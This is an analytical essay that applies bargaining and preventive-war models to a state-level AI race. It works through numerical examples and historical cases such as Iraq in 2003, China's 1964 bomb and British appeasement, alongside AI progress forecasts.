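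Suppose the example lasts ten years, with war again wasting 0.2 a year. The leader could secure 0.1 a year from a war in the first year, 0.3 in the second, 0.55 in the third and 0.8 from the fourth year on. Fighting at once gives the follower 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the follower looks only one year ahead, it sees that the leader will be able to claim 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 over the remaining nine years. That leaves the follower up to 7.3, so waiting seems acceptable. The same comparison favours waiting in the second and third years. From the fourth year, though, the leader can claim 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so ten years of peace are worth at most 4.4 to the follower, less than the 7 it would get by fighting at once.

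Long build-ups also waste money every year, and the total can eventually exceed the cost of a war. That gives both sides a reason to fight, but also a reason to strike a grand bargain.

History suggests that governments seldom follow this logic as far as war. Across many countries, expected shifts in power explain less than 1% of the variation in when conflicts occur. Britain gave up influence in the western hemisphere as American power grew rather than fight to keep it. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim doesn't cover the shifts in power that didn't end in war.

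### How fast AI is moving

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, mostly as an assistant to human staff.

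Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, further automation could speed up progress again. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster.

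Forecasters responded by sharply shortening their timelines. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

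These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed. Three months later, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a result that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the August model. The forecasters have not settled on an explanation of why the model was wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns equally against plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow and plans that have no fallback if it doesn't happen by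 then.

### From faster research to a shift in power

The models depend on the change in what the leader could secure from the follower, which none of these numbers measures. That change depends first on the gap between the two. If a leader six months ahead doubles its pace and the follower does not, the gap after a year is 18 months of progress at the old rate. If both double their pace, it stays at six months of progress at that rate. The gap may also shrink. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would have much the same effect as the negotiated transfer of power in Chadefaux's model, but without the leader's consent. Better security at the leading laboratory therefore makes its lead last longer and gives the follower more reason to act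 early.

Military effects should also arrive later than gains in research. Armed forces have to build equipment, test it and train people to use it, so even if an AI designs a better interceptor in a week, building it will take longer. Even the AI Frontiers article described earlier forecasts its tenfold cut in military costs only by the mid-2030s. Cyber operations are the main exception, because they need no new factories. A shift large enough to satisfy Powell's condition within a year or two therefore looks unlikely for nuclear-armed rivals.

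Some who apply Fearon's theory to AI draw the darker conclusion that a leading state's rivals might rationally prefer to attack first. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and partners, but one that used superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be beyond such penalties. Its earlier promises would therefore have little credibility, and its rivals would depend on its goodwill for their sovereignty. On this view, rivals could accept superintelligence if the leader could guarantee to share the benefits, since that would offer them an attractive future. Supporters of the argument estimate a more than 50% chance that the first state to build superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

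That probability alone does not determine whether the follower should attack. Suppose the follower keeps 0.8 a year unless the leader dominates it, in which case it keeps nothing. A failed attack leaves it with the damage of the war and the same risk of domination. The table shows how likely domination must be for attack to be the better choice over a long horizon.

| What the follower keeps each year after a war | If an attack always stops the leader | If it works half the time |
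|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 62.5% | 77% |

At 50%, the case for attack holds if the war would be limited and fails if it would be very destructive. For wars between these extremes, it depends on whether the attack would work, which is doubtful because copies of a model can be stored anywhere.

The table also assumes that domination leaves the follower with nothing. If hardened defences or a partly credible promise left it 0.3 a year, the middle threshold for an attack that always works would rise from 37.5% to 60%. The leader can therefore weaken the case for attacking it by making domination less ruinous for the follower, even if domination remains possible. The follower can also reduce some of the harm itself while it waits.

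## When a government cannot tell whether the capability is being built

In the previous section, the leader was already growing stronger and the follower could see it. But states often grow stronger by choosing to invest in weapons, and a rival can try to deter that investment by threatening to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such investments, and that the threat is enough to keep the peace if everyone can see who is investing. Peace can break down when a state can arm in secret. The state may hope to reveal its new strength once nobody can respond, and a rival that suspects this may attack without conclusive evidence. If the target had no weapons programme, the rival has started a preventive war by mistake.

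### The game, move by move

The simplest version of the model has two periods and two players: a target, which may arm, and a deterrer, which wants to stop it.

1. The target decides in secret whether to arm. Arming costs it k, and the new capability is ready only in the second period.
2. If the target is arming, the deterrer finds out with probability p. Otherwise the deterrer sees nothing, either because there is no programme or because its spies have missed one.
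3. The deterrer attacks, which stops any programme, or it waits and offers the target a share of whatever they are disputing.
4. In the second period they bargain again, and a target that has armed gets more.

Let E be the amount that arming shifts from the deterrer's share to the target's in the second period. Let k be the target's cost of arming, and C the cost of a preventive war, which the deterrer bears in this model. If E is less than k, the target doesn't arm. If E is greater than k but less than C, the target arms, and the deterrer accepts a stronger target rather than fight. The difficult case is when E exceeds both k and C.

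Suppose the deterrer attacks whenever it detects a programme and waits whenever it sees nothing. A target that arms pays k and escapes detection with probability 1 − p, so it gains (1 − p) × E on average. It will therefore not arm if

(1 − p) × E ≤ k

In that case there is no hidden programme to worry about, the deterrer is right to wait when it sees nothing, and peace holds.

If the condition fails, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which each side acts with some probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options. If the target never armed, the deterrer would wait whenever it saw nothing, and the target could then profit by arming. If the target always armed, the deterrer would attack even when it saw nothing, and the target would have wasted its money. This equilibrium can describe officials who don't deliberately randomize, as long as the other side cannot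 predict what they will do.

Take the deterrer first. When it sees nothing, attacking costs it C for certain, and waiting costs it E if there is a hidden programme. The two are equal when it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is C / E. If the target arms with probability q, Bayes' rule puts that chance at q × (1 − p) / (1 − q × p). Setting this equal to C / E and solving for q gives

q = 1 / (p + (1 − p) × E / C)

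Now take the target. If the deterrer waits with probability r after seeing nothing, arming brings the target (1 − p) × r × E on average and costs k. The two are equal when

r = k / ((1 − p) × E)

### Why partial detection can increase arming

Let E = 0.5, C = 0.2 and k = 0.1. Peace is assured once (1 − p) × 0.5 is no more than 0.1, which means once the deterrer can detect at least 80% of programmes. Below that level, the formulas give these results:

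| Chance of detecting a programme | Target arms | Deterrer waits after seeing nothing | War | Wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 40% | 71% | 36% |
| 75% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 9% |
| 79% | 76% | 95% | 62% | 2% |
| 80% or more | never | always | none | none |

In the second row, the target has no programme 43% of the time, and the deterrer attacks it anyway in 60% of those cases. Mistaken wars therefore occur in 26% of all cases and make up 36% of all wars.

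As detection improves from 50% to 75%, war becomes less likely and mistaken war much less likely, but the target arms more often because the deterrer is more reassured by finding nothing. With these costs, the deterrer attacks only if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is at least 40%. If it could detect 75% of programmes and the target still armed 57% of the time, finding nothing would lower its estimate to 25%, and it would always wait. The target could then arm more often without provoking an attack, up to 73% of the time, when the deterrer's estimate would be back at 40%.

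Better intelligence does not lower the two sides' overall cost until detection reaches 80%, because extra arming offsets the reduction in the expected cost of war. At 50% detection, the average cost of war and arming together is 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.2. At 75%, it is 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.1, which is also about 0.2. In the worked example about waiting for a test, by contrast, a more accurate test always helped, because the developer did not respond to it.

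The sudden drop from a 62% chance of war to none is somewhat doubtful, because it depends on both sides knowing all four quantities and each knowing that the other knows them. A target that underestimates its rival's spies will still arm when the formula implies it should not, and the deterrer will still attack it. In practice the chance of war would probably fall gradually, and a government could not be sure which side of the drop it was on.

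### Why effective attacks are more often mistaken

Debs and Monteiro also study a longer game, in which an attack stops the target from arming for N periods and then the contest resumes. A more effective attack has a larger N, so the losses from war are smaller for each year of safety gained. If next year counts for 90% as much as this year, a war that causes losses of 0.2 works out at about 0.105 a year when it sets the target back one year, and about 0.049 when the setback lasts four years.

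In the two-period example, the nearest equivalent is to halve C from 0.2 to 0.1. At 50% detection, the target then arms 33% of the time instead of 57%, because it has more to fear. The deterrer still attacks in 60% of the cases where it sees nothing, because attacking less often would tempt the target to arm. The chance of war falls slightly, from 71% to 67%, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 36% to 60%, because fewer targets have programmes and the deterrer attacks just as often when it sees nothing.

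In the longer game, the deterrer can also pay the target not to arm. This resembles the grand bargain of the previous section, but the payment has to be larger if the target could cheat without the deterrer noticing. A larger payment makes attacking more attractive, because an attack disarms the target for a while without any payment. Debs and Monteiro prove that such a deal can fail even when both sides care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

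### Iraq in 2003: attacking over an unverified programme

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq, and the case broadly fits. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so for four years outsiders could see little of what it was doing. The inspectors returned in November 2002, and by the time the United States invaded the following March, they had found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

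American officials expected to win quickly and cheaply, and the attacks of September 2001 had made them much more afraid of what a hostile state might do with such weapons. In the model's terms, they thought C was small and E was large. If C is a tenth of E, a 10% chance of a hidden programme is enough to justify an attack, even if the government doubts its evidence. Iraq's failure to rearm also fits the prediction that a powerful deterrer will attack a target that its power has already deterred, though sanctions could also explain Iraq's restraint.

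The model explains the timing less well. Suppose officials had begun with a 60% belief in an active programme and thought inspectors had an even chance of finding one in four months. An empty search would have reduced that belief to 43%, and a second to 27%. If the threshold for attack was 40%, the United States should have waited for the second search. If it was 10%, it should have waited for four empty searches, which would have taken sixteen months. An official who thought Iraq could fool the inspectors nine times out of ten would have moved only from 60% to 57% after the first search, and would have seen little point in continuing. So the decision may have been consistent with the model, but only if officials had very little faith in the inspectors or expected very small losses from the war.

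They were wrong about the losses the war would bring. American troops stayed for more than eight years, and about 4,500 of them died, along with far more Iraqis. In the model, a decision-maker knows a war's losses in advance, but a real one who guesses half the true figure will also set the threshold for attack at half the correct level.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target has no way to show that it has nothing to hide. Iraq could have tried harder to show this, but Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. The model leaves out this motive because it has only two players. The motive could recur with AI, since a company that exaggerates its progress to investors, or a state that does so to impress a neighbour, may alarm a third party that takes the claim seriously.

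### China in 1963 and 1964: considering an attack and waiting

Forty years earlier, the United States had considered a preventive attack on a much larger country, China, where Mao Zedong had authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons effort in January 1955. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the nuclear facilities. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

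In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed possible measures, including sabotage, blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called overt force unrealistic, partly because nobody could ensure that China would keep a promise made under coercion. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to propose commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years before. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

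Burr and Richelson found that until then no civilian official had analysed in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did so in two studies. The first, which he circulated in October 1963, estimated that if China got the bomb, the United States would lose some influence in Asia but very little military power, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. Johnson expected China to use its weapons to deter attacks on its own territory. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, notes that Washington understood this motive well at the time.

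Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself and warned that it might miss facilities American intelligence had not found. It would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground and behind better air defences. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an unprovoked attack would do heavy diplomatic damage. Johnson did see one large benefit, since India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. He still concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

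On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than attacking its nuclear sites without provocation, and he agreed. They left open the options of attacking the sites if the two countries were already fighting for other reasons, and of approaching Moscow again. The new approach to Moscow also failed. The coming election may have influenced Johnson, who was running as the peace candidate. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

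The United States had little doubt that China was arming, so its problem was not quite the one Debs and Monteiro describe. When CIA director McCone explained to the other advisers why he wanted a spy flight over the test site, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who already regarded the test as inevitable, replied that its exact date did not matter for policy (McCone 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). In the model, a deterrer lets a target arm in plain view when it would lose more from war than from the target's new weapons. Robert Johnson thought this was true of China, while Kennedy had assumed the opposite without having anyone work it out.

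The uncertainty was about the details of China's programme, and American intelligence did badly on these. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, but it used uranium. They mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, and they thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far from finished when it was months away from producing enough material for a weapon. In late August 1964, after satellites had photographed the test site, the CIA estimated that the site could be ready within two months but that China would not test until after the end of the year. On 15 October it revised this to some time in the next six to eight months, and China tested the bomb the next day. One of the options was a commando raid on Baotou alone, which would have left the uranium plant at Lanzhou intact.

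These mistakes strengthen the case for having waited. They show how an attack can fail even when the target has a programme, whereas in the simple model every attack succeeds. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the programme, the average loss it prevents is half of E, so the deterrer must be twice as confident that the programme exists to justify attacking. With the earlier figures, the threshold rises from 40% to 80%.

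Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours. However, George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, complained that Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. India did test a device ten years later, but an attack would have delayed China's programme by only five years.

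In the meantime, the United States flew spy planes, launched satellites, tightened trade controls on equipment that might help the programme, and reassured its allies in Asia. It also announced on 29 September that a Chinese test might be near, which made the test somewhat less dramatic when it came. Officials could do all of this without knowing whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium.

### How well the model fits AI

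The frontier developers of 2026 resemble China in 1964 more than Iraq in 2003. Everyone knows that they are investing, and outsiders can see the larger datacentres and estimate how much electricity they use. But a foreign government cannot see how useful the systems inside could be to a military, or whether anyone is already preparing to use them that way. A secret AI programme might therefore be a small team adapting a commercial model to find submarines or break into military networks, in buildings that look the same as before.

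Commercial revenue makes arming cheaper and therefore harder to deter. Suppose sales cover nine-tenths of the cost, so that the net cost of arming, k, falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Assured peace then requires the deterrer to detect 98% of military programmes instead of 80%. If the investment is profitable, k is negative, and even perfect detection will not deter it. That last result is too strong, because the target in Debs and Monteiro's model loses only its investment when the deterrer attacks, whereas a company whose datacentres stopped working would lose its business as well. Still, a government has to threaten much greater losses to deter a profitable investment than a costly one.

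Commercial activity also causes false alarms. In the model, the deterrer never detects a programme that does not exist, so mistaken wars happen only when it attacks after detecting nothing. With AI, a new datacentre or a sudden silence from a laboratory may look like a military project when it isn't. Peace is then no longer assured even when detection is very likely. If the target never armed, every alarm would be false and the deterrer would learn to ignore them, so the target could then arm safely.

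With the original costs, if the deterrer detects 90% of real programmes and has no false alarms, there is no arming and no war. If it also has a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no programme, the target arms about 7% of the time, the deterrer attacks after 89% of alarms, and the chance of war is 14%. That is far below the 71% chance of war at 50% detection, but six in ten of these wars follow a false alarm, so a government should examine an alarm carefully before acting on it.

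By contrast, uncertainty about a system's military value favors waiting, at least when the alternative is war. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader has a powerful new system but sees only a 30% chance that it would shift the balance by 0.5. The expected loss from waiting is 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 the follower would lose by going to war, so it should wait. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in that model, but fewer than in models where everyone can foresee the shift. Officials who have heard confident predictions about AI for years may well discount the next one.

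That protection could disappear quickly. If a demonstration or a leak raised the 30% estimate to 60%, the average loss from waiting would be 0.3, and war would look worthwhile with the other figures unchanged. Contributors to the Perry World House volume consider whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. By this calculation, ambiguity discourages the follower from attacking, and the danger is greatest when the follower becomes fairly sure of the system's value and still has time to attack. Faster progress would shorten that period but also leave less time to check whether the alarm was false.

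The model also leaves out the possibility that the leader attacks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states could go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A leader that expects a secret attack on its datacentres might strike first, so either side could attack on suspicion.

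Sabotage costs less than open war, so a government can justify it on weaker suspicion, but this also makes mistakes more likely. In the example, if sabotage cost 0.05 and worked as well as an attack, a 10% suspicion would justify it. At 50% detection, 77% of these acts of sabotage would hit a developer that had no military programme. A government that thinks it has found a low-cost and lasting way to stop a rival's AI should expect to use it mostly against developers with no such programme, unless it can first find out what they are building.

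## When a government cannot tell what the rising side wants

A government can know how strong a rival is becoming and still not know what the rival will do with its strength. American officials accepted the Chinese bomb in 1964 partly because they expected China to use it only to deter attacks. If they had thought China meant to conquer its neighbours, they might have seen the same bomb as a reason for war.

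### Conceding in order to find out

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a state that is losing strength relative to a rising rival, with Britain in the 1930s as the example. The declining state doesn't know whether its rival's aims are limited. It would rather meet the demands than fight if they are, but otherwise it would rather fight as soon as possible, before it gets weaker. Standing firm early puts it in a stronger position if war comes but also makes an unnecessary war more likely.

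Suppose a rising state will fight if its rival refuses a demand. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that one concession will satisfy the rising state, a 20% chance that two will, and a 30% chance that nothing will. The rival loses 10 with each concession. It loses 40 in a war if it refuses the first demand, 50 if it refuses the second, and 65 if it refuses the third.

| Policy | One concession is enough (50%) | Two are enough (20%) | Nothing is enough (30%) | Average cost |
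|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at the first demand | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Concede once, then fight | 10 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Concede twice, then fight | 10 | 20 | 85 | 34.5 |

A second demand shows that one concession wasn't enough, so the chance that the rising state's aims are unlimited goes up from 30% to 60%. Fighting now would mean a loss of 50, while conceding again loses 10 + 0.6 × 65 = 49 on average, so the declining state narrowly prefers to concede. A third demand makes it certain that the rising state's aims are unlimited, and the declining state fights. Powell finds a similar pattern in equilibrium, where the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

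Conceding twice has the lowest average loss but also the worst single outcome, a loss of 85. If the rival turns out to have unlimited aims, the policy will look foolish in hindsight, even if it was a reasonable bet. The choice is also close enough that if the rising state grew slightly faster, so that the last war brought a loss of 70, the declining state should stand firm at the second demand.

### What Britain learned, and whether it was trying to learn

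Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and took the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, that autumn. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that the Nazi government explained its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A government that wanted only reunification would have done much the same, so these moves were weak evidence of larger aims. Suppose a British minister thought there was a 40% chance that Germany's aims were unlimited, and that the chance of it taking the Sudetenland was 90% if they were and 80% if they were limited. Seeing Germany take the Sudetenland would raise the minister's estimate that its aims were unlimited from 40% to only 43%.

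In March 1939 Germany occupied Prague, where most people were Czech. If a Germany with limited aims would have done that 5% of the time, and one with unlimited aims 80% of the time, the minister's estimate of the chance that its aims were unlimited would rise from 43% to 92%. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, drew the same distinction two days after the occupation. According to *Grave Questions*, a newspaper report of his Birmingham speech, he put Prague in a different category from the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland, and asked whether the occupation was "the last attack upon a small State" or a step towards dominating the world by force. He didn't answer, but on 31 March he promised British support for Poland's independence, in a statement reprinted in *The British War Blue Book*.

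Despite the apparent fit with Powell's model, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected a war eventually. In their account, the leaders also believed that the balance of power had already shifted to Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. This reverses Powell's premise, because Britain expected to get stronger by waiting. In the example, suppose war meant a loss of 65 at the first demand, 50 at the second and 40 at the third. Britain would then lose 65 by fighting at once and 20 + 40 = 60 by conceding twice before fighting, so conceding would be better even against a rival that it knew to have unlimited aims.

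Scholars still disagree about which account is right, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues challenged Ripsman and Levy within a year in *Correspondence* (2009). Money also mattered. *When states appease* stresses that Chamberlain had strong party and electoral reasons to spend at home, and *Rational Appeasement* (2004) shows with a series of models that a state with several challengers and limited resources may have to concede to one to deter the others. Britain, which also had to worry about Italy and Japan, fits that description.

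The two accounts imply different tests of a government's policy toward an AI developer. If the government is making concessions to learn what its rival wants, it needs to know in advance which step a rival with limited aims would not take. If it is buying time, it needs to be gaining on the rival. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing capacity, roughly China's position, can't simply assume it is gaining.

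### Why a rising side's good behaviour is weak evidence

A rising state's aims are harder to judge when it makes no demands, because it gives up little by behaving well while it is weak. Yoder explains that a weak riser has to cooperate whatever its aims, and that this constraint loosens as it grows. Showing hostile aims early would also invite opposition that could stop its growth. Its good conduct now is therefore a poor guide to its conduct later.

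Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have behaved that way, since cooperation let it keep growing without being contained. The United States hedged, opposing China in limited ways short of full containment, rather than trusting it or attacking it.

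Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States has much less reason to object to the first two motives than to the last two, so if China were driven by either of the last two, it would have good reason to talk about national identity instead. AI investment is similarly ambiguous, because datacentres can serve both industry and an army.

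### Making pretence pay less

Yoder (2019) argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment by a declining state can make a rising state's good behaviour better evidence of good intentions, because a hostile rising state then has less to gain by pretending.

Suppose a hostile rising side gives up 3 by behaving well today. If the government then accommodates it fully, it later gains 5 compared with what it would get under full containment. Pretending to be friendly leaves it 2 ahead, so it pretends. Now suppose the government will impose moderate opposition however the rising side behaves, which cuts the later gain to 2. Pretending would leave the rising side 1 behind, so it takes what it can now and reveals its aims.

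If the government began with a 40% belief that the riser was hostile, good behaviour under full accommodation would leave that belief at 40%, because both kinds of riser behave well. Under hedging, good behaviour would reduce it to zero, because only a benign riser would behave well. Real risers are less predictable, but if a fifth of hostile ones pretended to be benign under hedging and a tenth of benign ones misbehaved for reasons of their own, good behaviour would still reduce the belief to about 13%.

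Whether this is worth paying for depends on the prices. Suppose that accommodating a hostile riser costs the government 20 in the end, containing any riser fully costs 6, and hedging costs 1. A hostile riser that shows its aims early also does 3 units of damage before the government contains it. With a 40% chance of hostility, the average costs are:

- accommodating: 0.4 × 20 = 8
- containing: 6
- hedging: 1 + 0.4 × (3 + 6) = 4.6

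Hedging is the best of these policies when the chance that the rising side is hostile is between about 9% and 56%. The government should trust the rising side if the chance is lower and contain it from the start if the chance is higher.

The scheme works only if the government keeps opposing the riser after it has behaved well. Once the government is convinced that the riser is benign, however, it will want to stop hedging. A hostile riser that expects this will go back to pretending, because the later gain is 5 again. The government therefore has a small commitment problem of its own. Some remaining doubt helps, because the government has a reason to keep hedging as long as a few hostile risers still pretend, but it also means that a benign riser never quite earns full trust.

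Yoder concludes that the signals in this model are informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is then rational only if the declining state knows that the rising state's aims are incompatible with its own. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, reach a similar result in a model where the rising state chooses how far to push and the declining state can respond with anything from nothing to full war. The option of a limited response rules out war in that model, and the rising state can show its aims by holding back. In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, the deterrer could only attack or wait, and mistaken wars were common.

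This is reassuring about war but not about mistakes in general, because a government that hedges will put pressure on many risers that meant no harm. That pressure is justified only if it is mild and the riser can see that it is. Yoder's conclusion also concerns the riser's present aims. A leader's successor may want something else, and honest signalling by today's government or chief executive cannot settle that.

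### Stepping back to see what happens

Besides hedging, which reduces the later reward for pretending to be benign, a government can increase what a hostile riser gives up now by pretending. In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019), the declining state withdraws from a region, which removes a constraint on the riser there. If the hostile riser in the example could immediately take something worth 6 instead of 3, it would no longer hold back for a later gain of 5. A benign riser doesn't want to take it, so the decliner can then oppose a riser that takes it and accommodate one that doesn't.

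Yoder finds that withdrawal is most informative when a state withdraws early, while it is still strong, although most people think of it as a last resort for a state already in deep decline. The finding makes sense because a state gains little from information it can no longer act on.

Yoder's 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, compares the two methods and applies them to four cases. Britain withdrew from the western hemisphere around 1900 and gained a friendly United States. The United States pulled back from eastern Europe after 1945 and quickly learned what the Soviet Union wanted there. Britain opposed a rising Germany in the 1890s, and the United States did not oppose a rising Soviet Union during the Second World War. The cases largely support the theory, but the leaders involved were mostly unaware that their policies could reveal what the rising side wanted.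 The cases therefore show that withdrawal and pressure can produce information, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a government could use them deliberately for that purpose.

The method may also produce false alarms. Yoder later pointed out that the United States quarrelled with Britain in the nineteenth century over local matters that meant far more to Washington than to London. Those quarrels were a poor guide to American aims in the wider world, where the two countries mostly agreed. A British government that had used them to test American intentions would have mistaken a future ally for an adversary.

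Stepping back is safer when a government gives up something that a hostile rival values but that wouldn't make the rival much stronger. There are fewer such concessions in AI than in territorial disputes. Britain could leave the Caribbean to the United States without giving it the means to defeat the Royal Navy, but lifting chip controls would directly strengthen the rival.

### How long a hostile side is willing to pretend

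Everything so far depends on how much the riser cares about the future. In the example, a hostile riser that counts a later gain at 80% of its value treats it as worth 4, more than the 3 it gives up by pretending to be friendly, so it pretends. One that counts the gain at 50% treats it as worth only 2.5, so it shows its aims at once. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, studies a government that doesn't know which of these it faces. If the government initially believes there is a 40% chance that the riser is hostile, and thinks that half of hostile risers are patient, good behaviour lowers its estimate to 25%. If it knew that all hostile risers were patient, it would learn nothing from good behaviour.

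Haynes illustrates this with Kaiser Wilhelm II. By 1890 Wilhelm had decided that Germany should acquire colonies and build a fleet to challenge Britain's, but for seven years his government hid these ambitions and kept on good terms with London. In 1897 it changed course, although Germany's position was improving and it would probably have gained by waiting. Haynes attributes the change partly to the rise of the Social Democrats, which meant Wilhelm needed quick successes abroad. His shorter time horizon made German conduct more honest. But Haynes finds that under other conditions a shorter time horizon encourages states to hedge, and then even benign states struggle to show that they are benign.

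With AI, a hostile side may not have to pretend for long. Suppose a rising side loses 1 unit for each year it behaves well. Over seven years it would lose 7, more than the later gain of 5. A developer that expected a decisive advantage within eighteen months would lose only 1.5, so it would keep pretending even under the moderate hedge that cut the later gain to 2. Only a hedge that cut the gain below 1.5 would expose it. The faster the rise, the harsher the opposition has to be before good behaviour is evidence of good intentions, and the harder it is to keep that opposition from looking like an attack.

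### What people did when the game was real

These models describe what rational players would do. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested a related model on people. In a security dilemma, states with compatible aims end up in conflict because each distrusts the other. Andrew Kydd's model of it has two rounds. Kydd argues that two benign states can always find a first round with stakes high enough that a hostile state would rather cheat, but low enough that a benign one will risk cooperating. If both cooperate, they can trust each other in the second round, when the stakes are higher.

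The experimenters ran 18 sessions with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. In the second and last round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for cheating a cooperator, $0.33 if both cheated and nothing if only the other cheated. A hostile player earned $1 for cheating a cooperator and $0.67 if both cooperated, and the other payoffs were the same. A benign player should therefore cooperate in this round if the other is at least 50% likely to do so. First-round payoffs ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned $0.50 if they were right.

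Kydd's mechanism did work. When first-round stakes were a fifth of the later ones, fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from benign players, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When first-round stakes were twice the later ones, nearly 85% of cooperative signals came from benign players, but few benign players took the risk of sending one. Benign players were most likely to cooperate with each other in the second round when first-round stakes were intermediate.

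Cooperation was far less common than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicts that every benign pair will end up cooperating. Across all trust levels, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%, and the rate in the most favourable single combination was 54%. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust clearly mattered here, although Kydd had argued that it need not.

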